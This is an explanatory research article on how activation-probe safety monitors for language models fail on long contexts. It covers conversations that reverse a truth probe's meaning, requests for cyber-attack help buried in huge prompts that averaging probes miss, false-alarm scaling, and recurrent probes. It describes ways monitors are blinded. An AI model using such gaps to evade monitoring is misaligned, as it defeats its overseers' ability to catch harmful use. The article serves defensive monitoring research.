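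They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for generic science questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?", became negative. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way:

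| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

A monitor that used this direction to catch false statements would fail on exactly the topics where the conversation had misled the model. Testing it on generic questions wouldn't reveal the problem.

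The reversal appeared in most of the team's checks. It occurred in every layer where the probe worked reliably, starting about a third of the way through the model, and in a conversation that Gemma produced itself. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Qwen3 14B showed the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even with no conversation, so the team couldn't run the main test on it.

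They also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without labelled answers by looking for a consistent signal across yes-or-no questions. Of 100 runs, they kept the 70 that classified at least 90% of generic questions correctly without a prior conversation. After a conversation, these directions usually did worse than chance on questions about its topic, and often on generic questions too.

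The role the model is playing seems to matter more than the amount of text. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakra conversation, adding a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the margin part of the way back. Science fiction stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did, even though one of the prompts was for a ten-page story.

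None of this requires the dimension to grow. Suppose factual answers score +1 and non-factual answers −1, and a conversation swaps the scores. The activations still form the same set of points, so their dimension is unchanged by any measure, but the probe is now wrong about every answer. Lampinen and colleagues didn't measure dimension, so it might have grown in their experiments too. But a context only gets longer, so an effect that builds up with length can't easily explain a margin that swings back at the next turn.

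The effect of steering can also reverse. The team found that pushing the model's activations in a particular direction made it answer "yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it answer "yes" less often. On the consciousness questions, the push had similar effects with and without the conversation.

These results come from a small number of conversations, some of them deliberately dramatic, and cover only two concepts, factuality and ethics. A direction for harmful requests might be more stable.

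A probe can sometimes read information that the model fails to use. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models dialogues in which a user's preferences, such as for a type of food, changed several times. When the models answered with an old preference, a linear probe choosing among 21 values still gave the current one an average probability of 85% in a Qwen model and 82% in a Llama model. The information was therefore still there in a linear form, but the researchers had trained the probe on dialogues of the same kind, and a probe trained on short texts might not have found it.

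### Pooling scores over a long prompt

A probe can score every token, but a monitor often needs one decision for a whole prompt, so it has to combine the scores, which is called pooling. Pooling explains much of what went wrong when Google tested probes on long inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on only short prompts to detect requests for help with cyber attacks. They then hid similar requests among whole code repositories, at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

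The simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average, where each token's weight is e^s and *s* is a second score that the probe learns to compute. To see how context length affects both probes, suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 10, every other token scores −1, and an average above zero raises an alarm. Suppose also that the attention probe gives each token in the request 400 times the weight of any other token.

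| Pooling | 200-token prompt | 900,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.9 | −0.8 |
| Highest token | 10 | 10 |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 10 | 10 |

Both averages miss the request in the long prompt, even though every token has the same score as before. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm. With the last method, a short passage can still raise an alarm, but a single token has less influence. Kramár and colleagues used a version that takes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window and then takes the highest of these averages.

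Their results follow the same pattern:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Trained with attention, run with highest token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
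| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The test error is a weighted average over nine test sets. False alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks, because nearly all of a deployed model's traffic is harmless.

Training on long prompts gave the lowest error of any probe but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training hardware's memory. The automated search found a probe with nearly as low an error, 2.53%. A language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, producing about 2,500 designs. The best design pools by taking the highest and lowest value of each feature. It was trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to compare designs. The ten-token window is therefore cleaner evidence that a probe can handle long prompts without having seen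 any. Its error bars also overlap with those of the best design from the search.

These results also count against growth in dimension as the main cause of the failures. The redesigned probes used activations from the same layer as the probes that failed, with features learned from short prompts, and still detected at least 95% of the attacks in long prompts. If new directions had hidden the signal at each token, changing how the probe combined the tokens would not have recovered it.

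The best pooling method depends on the task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical care. Various kinds of averaging generally worked better than taking the highest-scoring token or window, probably because the evidence was spread throughout the conversation.

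Another option is to smooth the probe's scores across tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with ordinary averaging, then scored each prompt by the highest value of a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token. This method missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a system for blocking jailbreaks, instead applies smoothing while training its linear probes and gives the highest-scoring tokens the most weight in training.

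### More tokens, more chances for a false alarm

When any single token can raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate rises with length even if late activations look exactly like early ones. If each token has a probability *p* of a false alarm and the tokens are independent, the probability of at least one in *n* tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% over 100 tokens and 99.995% over 100,000.

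Successive tokens are not independent, since they share most of their context. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the same formula for repeated attempts at a task, and notes that without independence the rate can be anywhere from *p* to *np* (or to 1, if *np* exceeds 1). For 100,000 tokens, that range is 0.01% to 100%, so developers have to measure the rate on whole long texts.

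Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the monitor miss more harmful tokens. If scores on harmless tokens are independent and normally distributed, keeping the chance of a false alarm at 1% per text requires a threshold of 3.7 standard deviations above the mean for 100 tokens and 5.2 for 100,000. A harmful token that scored 4.5 would raise an alarm in the short text but not in the long one. The signal is equally strong in both, but someone who saw only whether the alarm was raised might conclude that the long context had obscured it.

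### Probes with memory

A probe with a ten-token window can't connect a harmful step to something the user said much earlier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* compares probes with and without memory on long AI agent sessions. The memoryless probe scored each token from its activation alone. The recurrent probe also kept a running state of 128 numbers, which it updated at every token.

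The recurrent probe was better than the memoryless probe at locating the harmful parts of a session. It scored 0.884 against 0.835 on a measure that covers false-alarm rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap was much smaller for detecting whether a session contained any harm (0.950 against 0.939). The two probes did about equally well when trained on 10,000 labelled passages instead of about a million.

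A memoryless probe still gets some context through the model's attention, which may be why it did nearly as well as the recurrent probe on whole sessions. It reduced each activation to 128 features, compared with 64 for the recurrent probe, but the extra features did not make up for the lack of memory.

A third probe, whose memory was an attention-weighted average of everything so far, scored only 0.786 at locating harm, worse than the probe with no memory. All three did worse on passages that came after more text, though the recurrent probe stayed ahead throughout. The content of the passages also changed with position, so length may not have caused the decline.

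### Ranking the causes of failure

Pooling over many tokens is the best-supported explanation for why probes miss attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues changed how a probe combined its scores, without training it on any long prompts, and the share of long attacks it missed fell from 88% to 3%. Simple arithmetic also predicts this failure, with no assumptions about how activations change.

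A change in a direction's meaning ranks next, below pooling, because Lampinen and colleagues didn't test a monitor for harmful requests and because a short conversation can be enough to cause the change. The cause of the reversal they found is fairly clear, since they kept the questions and the direction the same and changed only the conversation before the questions. The change in meaning could still be the more serious problem, because no pooling method can repair a direction that has reversed.

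A shift from the training data clearly contributes, but it is hard to separate from the other causes. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut the share of long attacks it missed to 1.3%, but retraining could help whatever the cause, because the probe could learn weights that suit longer averages or directions that avoid new variation. Other evidence comes from shifts that have little to do with length. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes significantly by adding as few as 32 examples from the deployment setting. Gao set thresholds to give false alarms on 10% of an AI agent's tasks, but the rate on new tasks was 19% to 20%.

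Growth in dimension is the explanation with the least evidence. Even if dimension does rise across texts, this would hurt a linear probe only where the added dimensions overlapped with the probe's direction, and it isn't needed to explain any result here. It is a more plausible threat to anomaly detectors that use a fixed subspace. Researchers could check this by measuring how much of the activations' energy lies outside the subspace at each position in long harmless texts.

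To test a probe, researchers could score the same final token after short and long harmless contexts, which avoids pooling. If the long contexts caused more false alarms, they could then use the intervention proposed for many-shot jailbreaking. Growth in dimension would be a likely cause only if removing the added variation, rather than the shift in the average, made the extra false alarms disappear.
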